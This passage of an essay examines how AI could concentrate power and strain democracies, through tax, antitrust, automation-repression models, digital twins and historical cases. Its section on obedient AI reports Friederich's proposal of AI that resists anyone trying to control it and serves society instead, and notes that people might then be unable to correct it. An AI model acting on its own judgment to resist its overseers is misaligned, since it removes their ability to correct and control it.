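4. Once strengthened, the rights will hold.

People who disagree about dividends, taxes or a shorter working week can all support this strategy, because it leaves those choices to later voters, who will know more about what AI has done. But the argument for it requires all four premises to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%.

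### Unchecked power

China's Great Leap Forward shows what can happen when nobody can stop a government. From 1959 to 1961, tens of millions of people starved while the state kept collecting and exporting grain, partly because officials who reported bad harvests risked punishment. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. A democratic government that ignored a famine would face criticism in the press and risk losing the next election.

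In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine draw a similar lesson from the Soviet Union. In communist theory, the party would concentrate power only temporarily, and then the state would wither away. In practice, Stalin used that power to rule by terror, and nobody at the top had a reason to give it up.

But abundance might make powerful people more generous. If AI made an economy 20 times larger, its owners could pay everyone today's average income and still keep 95% of output. Even a fairly selfish ruler might agree to that. Singapore became rich under a party that has governed since 1959, although its leaders held elections, kept the courts reliable for business and needed productive workers.

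People under an absolute ruler would have no remedy if the generosity stopped. If nine out of ten absolute rulers are generous, the chance that ten in a row are generous is only 35%. The true odds could be worse, since ruthless people probably try harder to get absolute power. The premise therefore seems safe as a claim about the long run, even if some rulers are kind.

### Voting without the power to strike

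People with little economic leverage have still won expensive rights. In 1990 Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act by 377 votes to 28 in the House and 91 to 6 in the Senate. The act required employers, shops and bus companies to make costly changes for disabled people, many of whom had no job.

But disabled people, like pensioners, live among workers, taxpayers and soldiers whom the government needs. Votes matter because officials count them honestly, losers leave office, and soldiers refuse to help a loser stay in power. If machines did the officials' and soldiers' jobs, elections might continue without deciding much. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy is left.

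Life under such a system could be quite comfortable. Rulers who no longer needed workers or soldiers might still provide basic services to keep people content, as the Gulf monarchies do. Von Knebel thinks these could be the most stable autocracies, because they would have popular support.

Political rights are a fairly good substitute for strikes under partial automation, when the government still depends on many people. Under full automation, these rights would need other support. A country could keep humans in the most important jobs, such as judge, election official and army officer. It could also give courts, legislatures and auditors AI systems as good as the president's to check what the president's systems were doing. Nobody has tested whether these arrangements would stop a determined government.

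### Which reforms, and is there time?

Governments can strengthen political rights quickly when they want to. On 7 March 1965, police in Selma, Alabama, attacked people marching for Black citizens' right to vote. President Lyndon Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act five months later. By 1967, the share of eligible Black Mississippians registered to vote had risen from about 7% to nearly 60%.

Bell and Korinek want governments to limit the inequality that AI causes and to protect democracy from it. To limit inequality, they would strengthen unions, stop taxing labour more heavily than machines, and steer research towards AI that helps workers do more. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) consider nine policies for encouraging this kind of AI, including antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. They think firms invest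 too little in it, partly because of a pervasive ideology that favours automation.

To protect democracy, Bell and Korinek propose making elections more secure, transparent and accessible, and paying for campaigns with public money. They would close the "revolving door" through which officials move into jobs in the industries they regulated. They also propose letting citizens decide on parts of the public budget and designing AI systems that calm political arguments.

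Some cities have tried parts of this programme. Since 2017 Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers, which they can give to local candidates who accept spending limits. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business committee trying to change the city council, and most of the candidates the committee backed lost. The vouchers may not have been the main reason, because Amazon's donation itself became a campaign issue. The vouchers also could not stop the donation, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that companies may spend without limit on independent campaigning.

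The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre pioneered participatory budgeting in 1989 by letting meetings of residents decide much of its investment spending. Poor districts got more money for water, sewers and paving. But the process depended on the goodwill of whoever ran the city, and a later government suspended it in 2017.

Bell and Korinek (2023) argue in *AI's Economic Peril* that protecting democracy could have "virtuous multiplier effects", because a healthier democracy would also reduce inequality. Lower inequality would in turn strengthen democracy, reversing the loop in which inequality and weak democracy reinforce each other.

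#### Competition policy and selection by lot

Carvalho wants competition authorities to return to the original purpose of American antitrust law. Since the 1970s and 1980s, they have mostly asked whether a merger would harm consumers, for instance by raising prices. Senator John Sherman, the main author of the first federal antitrust act in 1890, also worried about power and warned against submitting to "an autocrat of trade".

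The usual measure of concentration in an industry adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. Four companies with 25% each score 2,500, and a merger between two of them raises the score to 3,750. This measure would miss somebody who controlled companies in many industries.

In Carvalho's example, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls 111 companies worth a total of $300 billion but has a claim to only about 30% of that value. Carvalho proposes that regulators map such networks of control before they approve a merger, and identify the suppliers that everybody else depends on.

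Carvalho expects the AI industry to resist by lobbying, using lawyers and trying to make regulators see the world as it does. Citizens might then have to rely on one part of the elite to oppose another. Something like this happened in the 2026 midterms, when Anthropic helped fund candidates who favoured stricter rules than other AI investors wanted.

Campaign money is less useful for influencing people who never run for office. Carvalho therefore suggests choosing the members of some decision-making bodies by lot, as ancient Athens did for its councils and juries. An assembly of 100 people drawn at random has only about a 1% chance of including anyone from the richest 0.01% of the population. If 60% of citizens favour a policy, there is a 97% chance that most of the assembly will too, at least before the members hear the arguments.

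The members would know less about policy than professional politicians do, and voters couldn't remove them for doing badly. AI advisers could fill gaps in their knowledge, but the companies that built the advisers might then influence the assembly without funding any campaigns. Ireland's cautious compromise was an assembly that could only advise, so parliament and the voters kept the final say. Its 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge recommended legalising abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

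#### Repairing institutions with the same institutions

Most of these reforms need the approval of the institutions they are supposed to repair. Politicians who won under the present rules often have little reason to change them, and large donors have a strong interest in keeping them. In 2021 the US House of Representatives passed the For the People Act, which would have made voting easier and matched small donations with public money, but Republicans in the Senate blocked it. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) write in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that AI agents are arriving at a moment of "acute vulnerability" for liberal democracies.

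This objection is serious, but it applies at least as strongly to the alternatives. A tax on computing power, a public wealth fund and a ban on superintelligence would all need a legislature that could resist the industry.

Voters can also change the government of a damaged democracy. In Poland the governing party had spent eight years taking control of the public broadcaster and the constitutional court, but the opposition won the 2023 election, in which turnout reached 74%. The new government then struggled to undo the changes to the courts, partly because the president could veto its laws. Protecting institutions is probably much easier than restoring them.

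That makes timing important. Carvalho thinks the erosion of democracy will reach a point of no return, and Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, warn that the public may miss its chance to shape AGI if it doesn't act now. Today's low unemployment helps, because workers still have most of their bargaining power. But voters who haven't yet lost anything may see little need for reform.

### The narrow corridor

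A stronger state can protect liberty or threaten it. *The Narrow Corridor* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2019), which borrows Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, argues that a country can lose its freedom under either a "despotic Leviathan", which is too powerful for society to restrain, or an "absent Leviathan", which is too weak to keep order, provide services or protect anyone's rights. Liberty survives in a corridor between them, where state and society are both strong. To stay there, citizens have to become better at controlling the state as it becomes more capable.

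*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives several reasons why the corridor is narrow. Governments and private groups keep trying to gain power. The right balance depends on a country's history, so one country can't just copy another's institutions. New technology can also suddenly strengthen one side, as factories once strengthened workers.

AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government could use it to watch everyone, or private groups could use it to hide their activities, manipulate elections and organise insurgencies. Bullock and colleagues examine AGI's effects on officials, agencies and elections.

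#### Officials

AI agents could do much of the work that now requires an official's judgement, while people approve the results. This might make government fairer. The US tax agency uses an automated system to audit many low-income workers who claim a tax credit, largely because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. These audits disproportionately affect Black single mothers. Better AI could also check the complicated returns of rich people.

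Better AI could also enforce every rule all the time. In 2022 Tesla had to recall its self-driving software because it let cars roll through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. The police usually overlook this, but the software made every violation visible to regulators. Bullock and colleagues worry that perfect enforcement would be oppressive, because legislators wrote many laws assuming that officials would be lenient. But they add that it might push legislators to repeal bad laws.

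Accountability is another problem, because nobody can punish an AI official in the ordinary sense. If many agencies use the same model, one flaw can also harm people in all of them at once.

#### Agencies

A single automated system, running as many copies as needed, could take over the work of thousands of officials in an agency. Decisions would be faster and more consistent, but far fewer people would control them. Suppose a minister wants to stop paying benefits to the opposition's supporters. In a benefits office with 10,000 caseworkers, the minister would need many of them to cooperate, and one would probably tell a journalist. If software replaced the caseworkers, the minister would need the cooperation of only the engineers who run it, and there might be ten of them.

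Bullock and colleagues consider such centralisation incompatible with a free society, and they want agencies to combine AI with human oversight. Their example of a fraud-detection system suggests that a good model may achieve little without a good agency to use it. The system identified bogus companies, and inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the tax department had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

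#### Elections

Researchers have begun to build "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens' political preferences. A twin could respond to public consultations, and perhaps vote, on behalf of a citizen who has no time. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin right in 99% of cases might be a reasonable proxy.

Even so, small errors matter if they all favor the same party. If twins cast every vote and 1% of those votes wrongly switched from one party to the other, the gap between the parties would change by two percentage points. Bullock and colleagues also ask whether people who let a machine vote for them give up a meaningful part of democratic life.

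Their proposed safeguards include technology that lets an agency check one fact about a person without seeing their other data, better methods for inspecting how AI systems reach decisions, and local experiments before national ones. They praise Community Notes on the social network X, where users add corrections to posts and a published algorithm favours corrections that people on different political sides find helpful.

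The corridor is more useful as a warning than as a forecast, because nobody can measure where its edges are and so the theory could fit almost any outcome. The warning is that reformers could easily make the mistake of giving the state a new power, such as digital identity cards, without also giving citizens a new way to control it.

### Would stronger rights last?

Rights that Congress strengthened in a few months can weaken again. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the part of the Voting Rights Act that determined which states needed federal approval to change their election rules. Several of those states soon tightened their rules.

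*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) describes a much greater threat. In its model, capitalists own the machines and workers live on wages. Each worker has only a rough idea of how strong the regime is and joins a revolt if enough others seem likely to join. Automation raises capital's share of income and makes a successful revolt more likely. Individual companies ignore this risk, so they automate more than is good for capitalists as a group.

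A government that represents the capitalists can respond by restricting automation, by paying for public services that workers would lose in a revolt, or by repression. Preventing revolt through services becomes more expensive as automation proceeds, because there is more inequality to offset. Repression costs the same share of output however much work machines do. As capital accumulates, the government therefore turns to repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. This remains true when companies can also create new kinds of work for people.

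In an extension of the model, the society starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority, and they tax income at the highest rate they can collect, t. The capitalists can overthrow the democracy and repress the workers. This costs a share R of total output and fails with probability x. Once nearly all income goes to capital, the capitalists gain from a coup if

t > 1 − (1 − x)(1 − R)

Suppose repression costs 20% of output and has a 10% chance of failing. The right-hand side is then 28%, so capitalists gain from a coup if voters tax capital at a higher rate than that. If capital earned only half of all income, a rough version of the same calculation gives a threshold of 46%. The threshold falls as capital's share of income rises because repression takes a smaller share of capitalists' income. It takes 40% when they earn half of all income, but only 20% when they earn all of it.

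A democracy that gets better at collecting taxes therefore also gives owners more reason to overthrow it. The model suggests that reformers should make repression harder at the same time. In the model, if repression cost 50% of output and failed 30% of the time, owners would tolerate taxes of up to 65%. Strict limits on surveillance would help, as would soldiers and police who can refuse orders. But Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI may make repression cheaper.

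The model probably overstates the danger to rich democracies. It assumes that all the owners can act together and that workers always vote for the highest possible tax, but real owners compete with one another and many voters dislike very high taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues also leave out lobbying and campaign donations, which they think could prevent a coup by making democracy less costly for owners. If they are right, taking money out of politics might give owners more reason to use force.

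No systematic evidence yet shows how automation affects the choice between redistribution and repression. The model is therefore a poor basis for predicting coups, but it gives good reason to doubt that political rights will last just because a country once wrote them into law.

### The problem with obedient AI

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that advanced AI would threaten democracy even if it always tried to do what its operators wanted, a property that many researchers aim for and call intent alignment. He thinks that if such AI were far more capable than people, it would give its operators enormous power. The danger of AI escaping human control should mostly disappear once developers learn how to prevent it. But the danger of abuse would last as long as the AI existed, because even if its first operators were benevolent, somebody would eventually misuse it.

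Friederich considers several ways for liberal democracies to prevent this and finds none very promising. Rival operators might restrain one another, as nuclear powers do, but a country could deny an AI attack more easily than a nuclear strike. Rivalry between countries would also do little for people whose own government used AI to oppress them. A ban would require intrusive enforcement and a clear line between AGI and other AI, and other countries could still develop AGI.

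A democracy could instead let only elected leaders use the most powerful systems, under strict rules. Friederich objects that an obedient system would help a leader who decided to break those rules. It would be like an army that put the leader's wishes above the constitution, and it might be too strong for anyone else to resist.

He tentatively proposes building AI that does not obey any particular person. It would serve society across generations and resist anyone who tried to take it over, somewhat like a constitutional court. But people might be unable to correct such a system if its designers made a mistake.

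Splitting control would be less drastic. Friederich's objection is most convincing when one leader commands one dominant system. A law could require a judge, a legislative committee and the head of government to approve dangerous uses, and developers could train the system to refuse orders that lacked their approval. This concedes part of the objection, since an AI that refuses unlawful orders is not fully obedient. The arrangement would fail if a leader could secretly obtain an unrestricted copy. But people could still correct the AI, and democracies already divide control over budgets and armies in a similar way.

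### Spreading AI without spreading its dangers

Drago and Laine would rather stop anyone from having a dominant system. They fear that after an AI disaster, frightened governments would put the technology under central control and never give up that control. They cite a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which everyone has to wear cameras and microphones so that the authorities can prevent mass destruction. They propose making disasters less likely, which would make it safer to spread AI widely, and strengthening democratic institutions.

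Much of the plan therefore consists of defences against misuse. Companies that make DNA to order would have to verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments would monitor sewage for fast-spreading germs, and buildings would use ultraviolet light to kill germs in the air. Programmers would use AI to rewrite insecure old software. Drago and Laine want governments to fund such projects on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid vaccines.

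They want to spread AI by enabling people and small firms to adapt models to their own needs and run them on their own hardware. They would bar AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Their political reforms include new campaign finance rules, stronger bureaucracies, and faster courts and legislatures. Without faster courts and legislatures, a president who used AI could finish acting before anyone else had time to object.

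A calculation with invented numbers shows why the defences matter. Suppose a million people have an AI that could help them start a pandemic, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of starting one in a given year. The chance of at least one pandemic would be 63% a year. If defences stopped 99% of the attempts that would have succeeded, that chance would fall to 1%.

Central control has its own risk, which also accumulates. If a government that controlled all advanced AI had a 1% chance each year of turning it against its people, the chance of it doing so within 50 years would be 39%.

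Wide access is therefore attractive where defences are good, but it could be disastrous where attackers have a lasting advantage. Governments would probably have to restrict some AI capabilities there, and somebody would have to control access to them. Drago and Laine's plan reduces the conflict between safety and dispersed power but does not remove it.

The plan also needs time, and there may be less of it than Drago and Laine hoped. In 2025 they expected people to stay competitive for at least a few more years, but AI agents have since become much better at freelance work.

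### When a majority wants to ban or seize AI

Stronger democracy would also make it easier for a majority to restrict what other people do with AI. Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all, and voters could reasonably decide to ban it. The effect on liberty would depend on what was banned. Inspectors might only need to watch a limited number of big data centres to stop companies from training the largest models, but they would have to search private computers to stop people from running existing models at home.

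A majority might also want the state to take over AI companies. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this without authority from Congress. That precedent would make it harder for a president to seize AI companies without Congress's approval. It would protect the companies less against Congress itself, which can take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation.

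Courts that protect owners can also block reforms that most people need. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week, because it interfered with freedom of contract. If judges struck down taxes on machines or public stakes in AI companies on similar grounds after a large distributional shock, they could leave millions of people poor.

A constitution could give majorities wide freedom to decide how much of the income from AI the public receives and which systems are too dangerous to build. Courts would concentrate on protecting fair elections, free speech and the right to a fair hearing for everyone, including owners. This division would still be hard to apply to AI models, because the same model can be a company's property, a newspaper's research assistant and a potential weapon.

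## Doubts about that strategy in unstable societies

Courts can protect elections and free speech only where governments obey judges and defeated politicians leave office. In many countries they don't, and several political scientists argue that more political freedom can make such countries more violent. If they are right, advice that suits Denmark might do harm in South Sudan.

A society is unstable if the state lacks the capacity to govern most of its territory, or if any group strong enough to threaten the government rejects the rules for gaining and losing power when it loses.

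A poor democracy can pass both tests. Ghana's income per person is less than a tenth of Britain's, yet power has passed peacefully between its two main parties four times since 2001. Its weakness in an automation shock would be that the government could not afford much compensation.

A half-democratic regime holds contested elections but tilts them towards whoever is in office. Some of these regimes are stable, such as Singapore, which has one of the world's most capable states. Pakistan is less stable. Its army has seized power three times, and no prime minister has completed a five-year term.

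A rich but polarised country has a capable state and voters who deeply distrust each other. After the 2020 US election, a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result. Judges and election officials from both parties upheld the result, and Joe Biden took office on schedule. The United States would have failed the second test if the people who rejected the result had included enough soldiers and officials to block the handover.

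### Factories and stalled development

Many poor countries, including South Korea, began to grow rich by exporting goods made with cheap labour. Boix expects partial automation to prevent others from doing the same. Suppose sewing a jacket takes $3 of labour in Bangladesh and $25 in Germany, and shipping it to Germany costs $2. A clothing company saves $20 by sewing in Bangladesh. If a robot can sew the jacket for $2 in either country, the company saves the shipping cost by sewing in Germany.

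Middle-income countries would then have to move into more valuable work. Boix thinks they could keep growing if investment and innovation were cheap enough, but they would probably lose export markets first. The poorest countries have little industry to lose, but they might never industrialize and would go on selling raw materials and tourism. Under full automation, the outcome depends on the price of machines. If robots became cheap, as mobile phones did, even poor countries could make goods for themselves.

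Boix expects that a shrinking middle class would weaken existing democracies in poorer countries and make dictatorships less likely to liberalize. Because compensation might be unaffordable, Boix suggests letting more people migrate to rich countries, but gradually, since voters there might revolt.

So far, the evidence on whether robots bring factories home is mixed. Marius Faber found in *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) that robots in the United States reduced employment in the parts of Mexico most exposed to them. But Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots bought more from lower-income countries, apparently because the firms grew. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, then closed both by 2020 and moved some of the technology to suppliers in Asia.

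Office work may be a more immediate problem, because no factory has to move. The Philippines employs about 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced services, and a foreign client can replace them by changing a software contract.

### Who gains from AI, and when

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate how unevenly countries could gain from AI. Their estimates come from an IMF model of the world economy and depend on how much of a country's work AI can affect, how prepared the country is, and whether it can get the necessary chips and data. In their faster scenario, AI raises US output by 5.6% over a decade and world output by nearly 4%. Rich countries gain up to twice as much as low-income ones. If access to AI is limited, the US gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation reduces the gap but doesn't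 eliminate it.

These figures are best read as a guide to who gains more, because the model assumes AI raises productivity by at most 2.4% in ten years. It also leaves out unemployment and inequality within countries.

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) is more hopeful. It reports that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group and 18.7% in the richer one. On these numbers, poorer countries face less than a third of the risk and have nearly the same potential benefit. They also don't need to build the best models, since small, cheap tools can help a nurse make a diagnosis or a farmer choose when to plant.

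But the losses may come first. *Dawn* reports that a study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization found that workers in jobs AI could automate are often already online, while many of those it could help lack reliable internet access. In some rich countries two in three people use AI tools, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries, according to *The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the United Nations Development Programme. Cheap tools alone won't fix this. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) recommend that countries where skills are low invest in people's ability to learn and adapt the technology, as well as in access to it.

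The early gains also go to few people. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used data on how people in different countries use Anthropic's models to build an index of how concentrated the value of that use is across occupations. The index averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries and is close to 1 in developing ones, where a small group of professionals produces virtually all of the value. The data come from one company, and people who use cheaper chatbots on basic phones may be a broader group.

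Age could make this division more likely to cause unrest. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) models Asian economies and finds that poorer countries adopt AI later and at first grow more slowly because capital becomes more expensive. In the model, income also shifts within countries from young workers to older people with assets. In sub-Saharan Africa, where half the population is under about 19, a government could face a very large number of young people with neither assets nor good jobs.

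### Income that leaves the country

Taxing the winners is harder when they live abroad. Growiec and colleagues include this problem in their model through two numbers, ζ_K and ζ_AI, the shares of a country's capital and AI that foreigners own. Without taxes or public payments, residents' income is

wages + (1 − ζ_K) × capital income + (1 − ζ_AI) × AI income

In the earlier example, an economy's output rises from 100 to 150 while wages fall from 60 to 45. Capital earns 75 of the new output and AI software earns 30. Suppose residents used to own everything, but foreigners now own 60% of the capital and 90% of the software. Residents then get 45 in wages, 30 from capital and 3 from software. Their total income falls 22%, from 100 to 78, even though the country produces 50% more.

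The inequality figures could look reassuring. Wages would make up 58% of residents' income, close to the original 60%, because the biggest winners are in another country. Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can reduce measured inequality this way, but only by reducing residents' total income.

A 25% tax on the 72 that goes abroad would raise 18 and bring residents' income to 96. But if the owners could make four-fifths of that income appear to arise elsewhere, the tax would raise only 3.6. AI companies are well placed to do this. A Kenyan firm can buy the services of a model that runs in Oregon, under a contract with an Irish subsidiary. That subsidiary can then pay most of its revenue to a company in a tax haven for the right to use the software.

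Under OECD tax rules, a country can tax an online business only if the business has a fixed establishment there, the Kenyan legal scholar Lyla Latif explains in taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*. The global minimum tax helps less than its supporters hoped. In January 2026 the US government got American companies exempted from key parts of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026). The United States has its own minimum tax of 14%, but it applies to a much narrower base, as Bruegel's *Has global minimum tax survived Trump* explains.

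African countries have pushed for a United Nations tax convention that would give more taxing rights to the countries where customers live. Delegates are discussing it in Nairobi until 10 December 2026, and the General Assembly plans to vote in September 2027. One draft protocol covers digital services and sets out which country counts as the source of the income. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports broad support for avoiding overlapping claims, but no agreement on whether to tax sales or profits.

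The choice between taxing sales and taxing profits matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a company sells $100 million of AI services in Kenya. A 5% tax on sales raises $5 million and is easy to collect. The tax takes half the company's profit if its profit margin is 10%, but five times its profit if the margin is 1%, in which case the company would raise its prices or leave. A tax on profits avoids this problem, but Kenya would have to work out how much of a global company's profit belongs there. Kenya's delegates called the draft rule for working this out prone to abuse.

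Even a good treaty would bind only the countries that ratify it, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, left the talks in February 2025. Poor countries could still tax local sales of AI services without a treaty, as some already do with other digital services, if they were willing to risk American retaliation.

### When participation outruns institutions

The political doubt is older than AI. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), Samuel Huntington argued that countries become unstable when people enter politics faster than institutions can handle their demands. He wrote the argument as three ratios:

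- Social mobilisation / economic development = social frustration
- Social frustration / opportunities to get ahead = political participation
- Political participation / political institutionalisation = political instability

Nobody can calculate these ratios, but they make the argument clear. Schools, cities and newspapers lead people to want more. If the economy doesn't provide it and people can't get ahead on their own, they turn to politics. Weak parties, courts and agencies can't satisfy or restrain them, so they riot or support a coup. Automation could both increase frustration and reduce people's chances of getting ahead, by leaving educated people without the office jobs they expected.

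In data Huntington cited, about half of the least literate countries were unstable, compared with nearly all of those with middling literacy and about a fifth of the most literate. This fits the theory, but it is a simple comparison, and the least literate group had only six countries. Huntington admired the Soviet Union's political institutions, which collapsed 23 years after he wrote.

#### Elections and violence at home

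In *Democracy, Development, and Conflict* (2008), Paul Collier and Dominic Rohner compared countries' incomes and political systems with several kinds of political violence, from riots to civil war. Democracy was associated with less violence in richer countries and more in poorer ones, and the relationship reversed at an income of about $2,750 per person a year. They argue that democracy gives people fewer reasons to rebel but also makes it harder for governments to repress rebels, and that the second effect is stronger in poor countries.

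Collier, Anke Hoeffler and Måns Söderbom found that elections after civil wars mostly change the timing of the risk of renewed war, which falls in the year before the vote, when every side hopes to win, and rises in the year after. In Kenya, which had not come out of a civil war, a disputed count in the presidential election of December 2007 led to violence that killed more than 1,100 people.

Half-democratic regimes have a reputation for civil war that rests partly on circular evidence. Håvard Hegre and colleagues found in 2001 that these regimes had more civil wars than either full democracies or harsh dictatorships. But the index they used counted some countries as half-democratic partly because they had violent factions. James Vreeland showed in 2008 that the finding disappeared without the parts of the index that reflected this violence.

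#### Democratisation and war between states

The political scientists Mansfield and Snyder argue that incomplete democratisation, a move from autocracy to a partly democratic regime, can also cause wars with other countries. Leaders need mass support but don't want to answer fully to voters, so they appeal to nationalism, and weak institutions can't stop them. In a 1995 article, Mansfield and Snyder estimated that states which went straight from autocracy to mass democracy were about twice as likely to fight a war in the next decade as states that stayed autocratic.

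In *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers* (2009), Narang and Nelson re-examined the later version of the claim, which concerns states with weak institutions. They found very few cases of such states going to war while partly democratising. The statistical link depended entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. Mansfield and Snyder defended their theory in a reply, but the break-up of one empire is not enough evidence for a general rule about democracy.

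The evidence is therefore stronger for violence at home than for war abroad. But Collier and Rohner's threshold is an average, and many poor democracies, including Ghana, have stayed largely peaceful below or near it.

### How machine income could raise the stakes

Boix argues that people accept elections when they expect to gain more by following the rules than by breaking them. Income from machines could change that calculation in countries where whoever wins office controls the revenue.

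Suppose a party that has just lost an election can either wait for the next one or fight, with a 30% chance of success and a cost of 5. Its chance of winning the next election is 40% if the election is fair, but only 10% if the government uses public money to tilt it.

| Value of holding office | Next election | Value of waiting | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Fair | 8 | 1 |
| 100 | Fair | 40 | 25 |
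| 20 | Tilted | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | Tilted | 10 | 25 |

In this example, the loser fights only when the prize is large and the next election is unfair. A country could therefore reduce the risk of fighting either by limiting how much money the winner controls or by protecting the loser's chance of returning to power. The second option is a strong reason to protect liberty even in an unstable society.

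Evidence from natural resources is similar. Collier and Hoeffler found in *Testing the Neocon Agenda* (2009) that in developing countries with large resource revenues, competitive elections were associated with slower growth, while checks and balances offset the harm. But resource revenues also seem to erode those checks over time.

Freedom to organise can also help violent groups. Rwanda legalised opposition parties in 1991, and the ruling party turned its youth wing into the militia that did much of the killing in the 1994 genocide. A private radio station urged the killers on. Automation could make recruitment easier if it left many young men out of work, and AI could write propaganda in every local language. Still, the Rwandan army and local officials organised much of the genocide, so restricting private groups would not have been enough to prevent it.

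Weak police are a further problem. Drago and Laine's plan to spread AI widely relies on governments to screen DNA orders and watch for new germs, which many states can't do. Criminals already move to such states. In parts of Myanmar that militias control, gangs have forced tens of thousands of people to work in online scam centres that target people around the world. A dangerous AI tool that anyone could download would be hardest to contain in places like these, and its victims could be anywhere.

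### Germany from 1930 to 1933

Weimar Germany, the usual example of the dangers of mass unemployment, also seems to show how a free society can elect the people who destroy it. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, 18.3% in 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932.

Yet Germany was becoming less democratic before Hitler took office. Parliament passed 98 laws in 1930 but only five in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees by President Paul von Hindenburg rose from five to 66. In November 1932 the Nazi vote fell to 33.1%. Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor two months later, on the advice of conservatives who thought they could control him. A British-style electoral system might well have given the Nazis a majority in July 1932, though critics often blame proportional representation for letting extremists into parliament.

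Freedom of association helped the Nazis. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied 229 German towns and found that people joined the party faster in towns with more clubs, such as choirs and hiking groups. The link did not appear in German states with more stable governments. Clubs spread whatever ideas were already circulating, and stable government limited the damage.

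Low state capacity is part of the explanation. The German state could tax and pay benefits, but the peace treaty of 1919 limited its army to 100,000 men, and by 1932 there were more than 400,000 Nazi stormtroopers. The government banned them that April, but a new chancellor lifted the ban in June to win Hitler's toleration, before anyone had really tested the state's strength.

The shock and the government's response to it both mattered a great deal. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021) that the Nazis did better in places where spending cuts and tax increases were more severe. But unemployment also reached about 25% in the United States, which remained a democracy. Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke compared 171 elections in 28 countries between the wars and found that long economic slumps helped the far right most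 in countries with a short history of democracy.

The shock probably would not have destroyed German democracy if the people at the top had wanted to keep it. The claim that Germany had too much democracy is the least convincing of the three explanations, since the president and his chancellors had mostly bypassed parliament for two and a half years. A government facing mass unemployment from AI might be tempted to bypass its legislature too.

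### Russia's privatisation in the 1990s

Russia is a closer match for the transfer of productive assets. After the Soviet Union collapsed, output fell by roughly 40% in eight years, and male life expectancy fell by six years between 1990 and 1994. Privatisation determined who owned the remaining assets, but it did not cause most of these declines, because output had begun to fall before privatisation started.

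Citizens received vouchers meant to spread ownership, but managers and workers took control of most companies, and managers usually held more power than workers. The most notorious sales came in 1995, when the government borrowed from banks and offered shares in big companies as security. Oneximbank, which ran the auction for 38% of the metals company Norilsk Nickel, won it for $170.1 million after the organisers disqualified a rival that had bid $355 million.

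The state was too weak to run an honest auction or protect small shareholders, and it needed the loans partly because it collected so little tax. But President Boris Yeltsin faced few checks. He had sent tanks against parliament in October 1993, and he authorised the share scheme by decree. The government could sell the shares only after the 1996 presidential election, so the bankers had a strong reason to help Yeltsin win. They funded his campaign, and businessmen close to him controlled major television channels.

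Joel Hellman's *Winners Take All* (1998) compares Russia with other post-communist countries. Hellman found that the main obstacle to reform was people who had grown rich from half-finished reforms, such as bankers and managers. He also found that governments more exposed to elections reformed further, although economists had feared that angry voters would stop painful reforms. Poland changed governments repeatedly in the 1990s, and its output was back above the 1989 level within about seven years.

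Daniel Treisman argued in *Loans for Shares Revisited* (2010) that critics had exaggerated the scheme's importance, since it covered only a few companies and their new owners often ran them well. This is a fair defence of the scheme's economics, but the episode still convinced many Russians that democracy meant theft, which helped Vladimir Putin present his concentration of power as a cure. A weak state with too few checks on power explains the unfair sales better than an excess of democracy does.

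### The sequencing fallacy

Huntington's argument suggests building a strong state first and holding elections later. Thomas Carothers called this the "sequencing fallacy" in a 2007 article. The plan depends on autocrats building independent courts and honest agencies, but most have good reason not to, because these would limit their power. Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan are well-known exceptions. People who want a vote may also refuse to wait.

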